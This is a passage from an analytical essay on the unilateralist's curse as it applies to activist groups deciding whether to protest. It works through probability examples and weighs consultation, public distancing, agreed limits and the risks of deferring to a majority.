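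Suppose a protest would lower the chance of success by 0.112, and each group's estimate of the effect has an error with a standard deviation of 0.112. Any one group has a 16% chance of wrongly believing that protest would help. If five groups make independent estimates and each acts on its own, the chance that at least one of them protests is

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58

With ten groups it is 82%. No group has to be reckless or selfish for this to happen.

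### Consultation, distancing and agreed limits

*Consultation* is the most direct remedy. If the five groups averaged their estimates and acted only if the average was positive, the chance of a mistaken protest would fall to about 1%. A majority vote would reduce it to 3%. These figures hold only if the groups' errors are independent. If all five had relied on the same misleading poll, consulting one another would help very little.

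Groups that cannot consult one another can each require a larger expected benefit before acting. For example, a group that knows four others are considering the same protest could decide to go ahead only if it expects a benefit of at least 0.09. If all five did this, the chance that any of them protested would fall to 16%, the same as for a single group deciding alone.

*Public distancing* can limit the damage after somebody has acted, and the Austrian experiment suggests that it helps moderates. But it removes only the harm from people confusing the groups. In the invented example, it would not stop rivals from speeding up. Even if it prevented all of the 0.03 loss from officials' distrust of campaigners, the value of the three strategies would rise from 0.286 to 0.308, still far below the 0.398 without protest.

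*Agreed limits* can do more, because they change the protest itself. Suppose the groups agreed to aim their protests at the whole industry instead of one company, and this removed the harm to inside work. All three strategies together would then be worth 0.495 if protest helped the law and 0.375 if it hurt. Protest would be worth adding if its chance of helping were above about 19%, compared with 82% for the original version. The movement should look for a change like this one before spending much effort on estimating q.

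Such an agreement works only if everyone can see whether the others are keeping it. They can see a protest's target but not the advice a group gives officials in private. An agreement also doesn't bind people who never joined it, and competition law may restrict what rival companies can agree on.

### The case against deference

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argued for a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position should give some weight to whether others would do the same. The danger is that groups will defer to a majority that is wrong. If Haines was right about the US civil rights movement, moderate groups would have received less money had the radicals deferred to the common view that they were doing harm.

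The curse also works in reverse. If a protest would *raise* the chance of success by 0.112 and any of the five groups could veto it, there would be a 58% chance that at least one group vetoed it by mistake. Requiring everyone's consent replaces the most optimistic group's errors with the most pessimistic group's. Majority voting avoids both extremes, but it favours whichever kind of organisation is most numerous, and those organisations may have funders or government contacts to protect.

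Deference can also remove the information that makes consultation useful. If small groups learn to repeat what the large ones think, five estimates carry no more information than one, and averaging them no longer corrects errors. Groups should therefore write down their own estimates before they hear anyone else's.

The unilateralist's curse gives groups a reason to be careful about acting alone, but much less reason to keep quiet. When a group publishes an argument for protest, the others usually have time to answer it, but a group that blocks a motorway has already acted for everyone. A sensible compromise would be to require groups to consult the others and reply to their objections, but let them act without permission if they can undo the effects. The case for waiting until others agree is much stronger when nobody could reverse the action.
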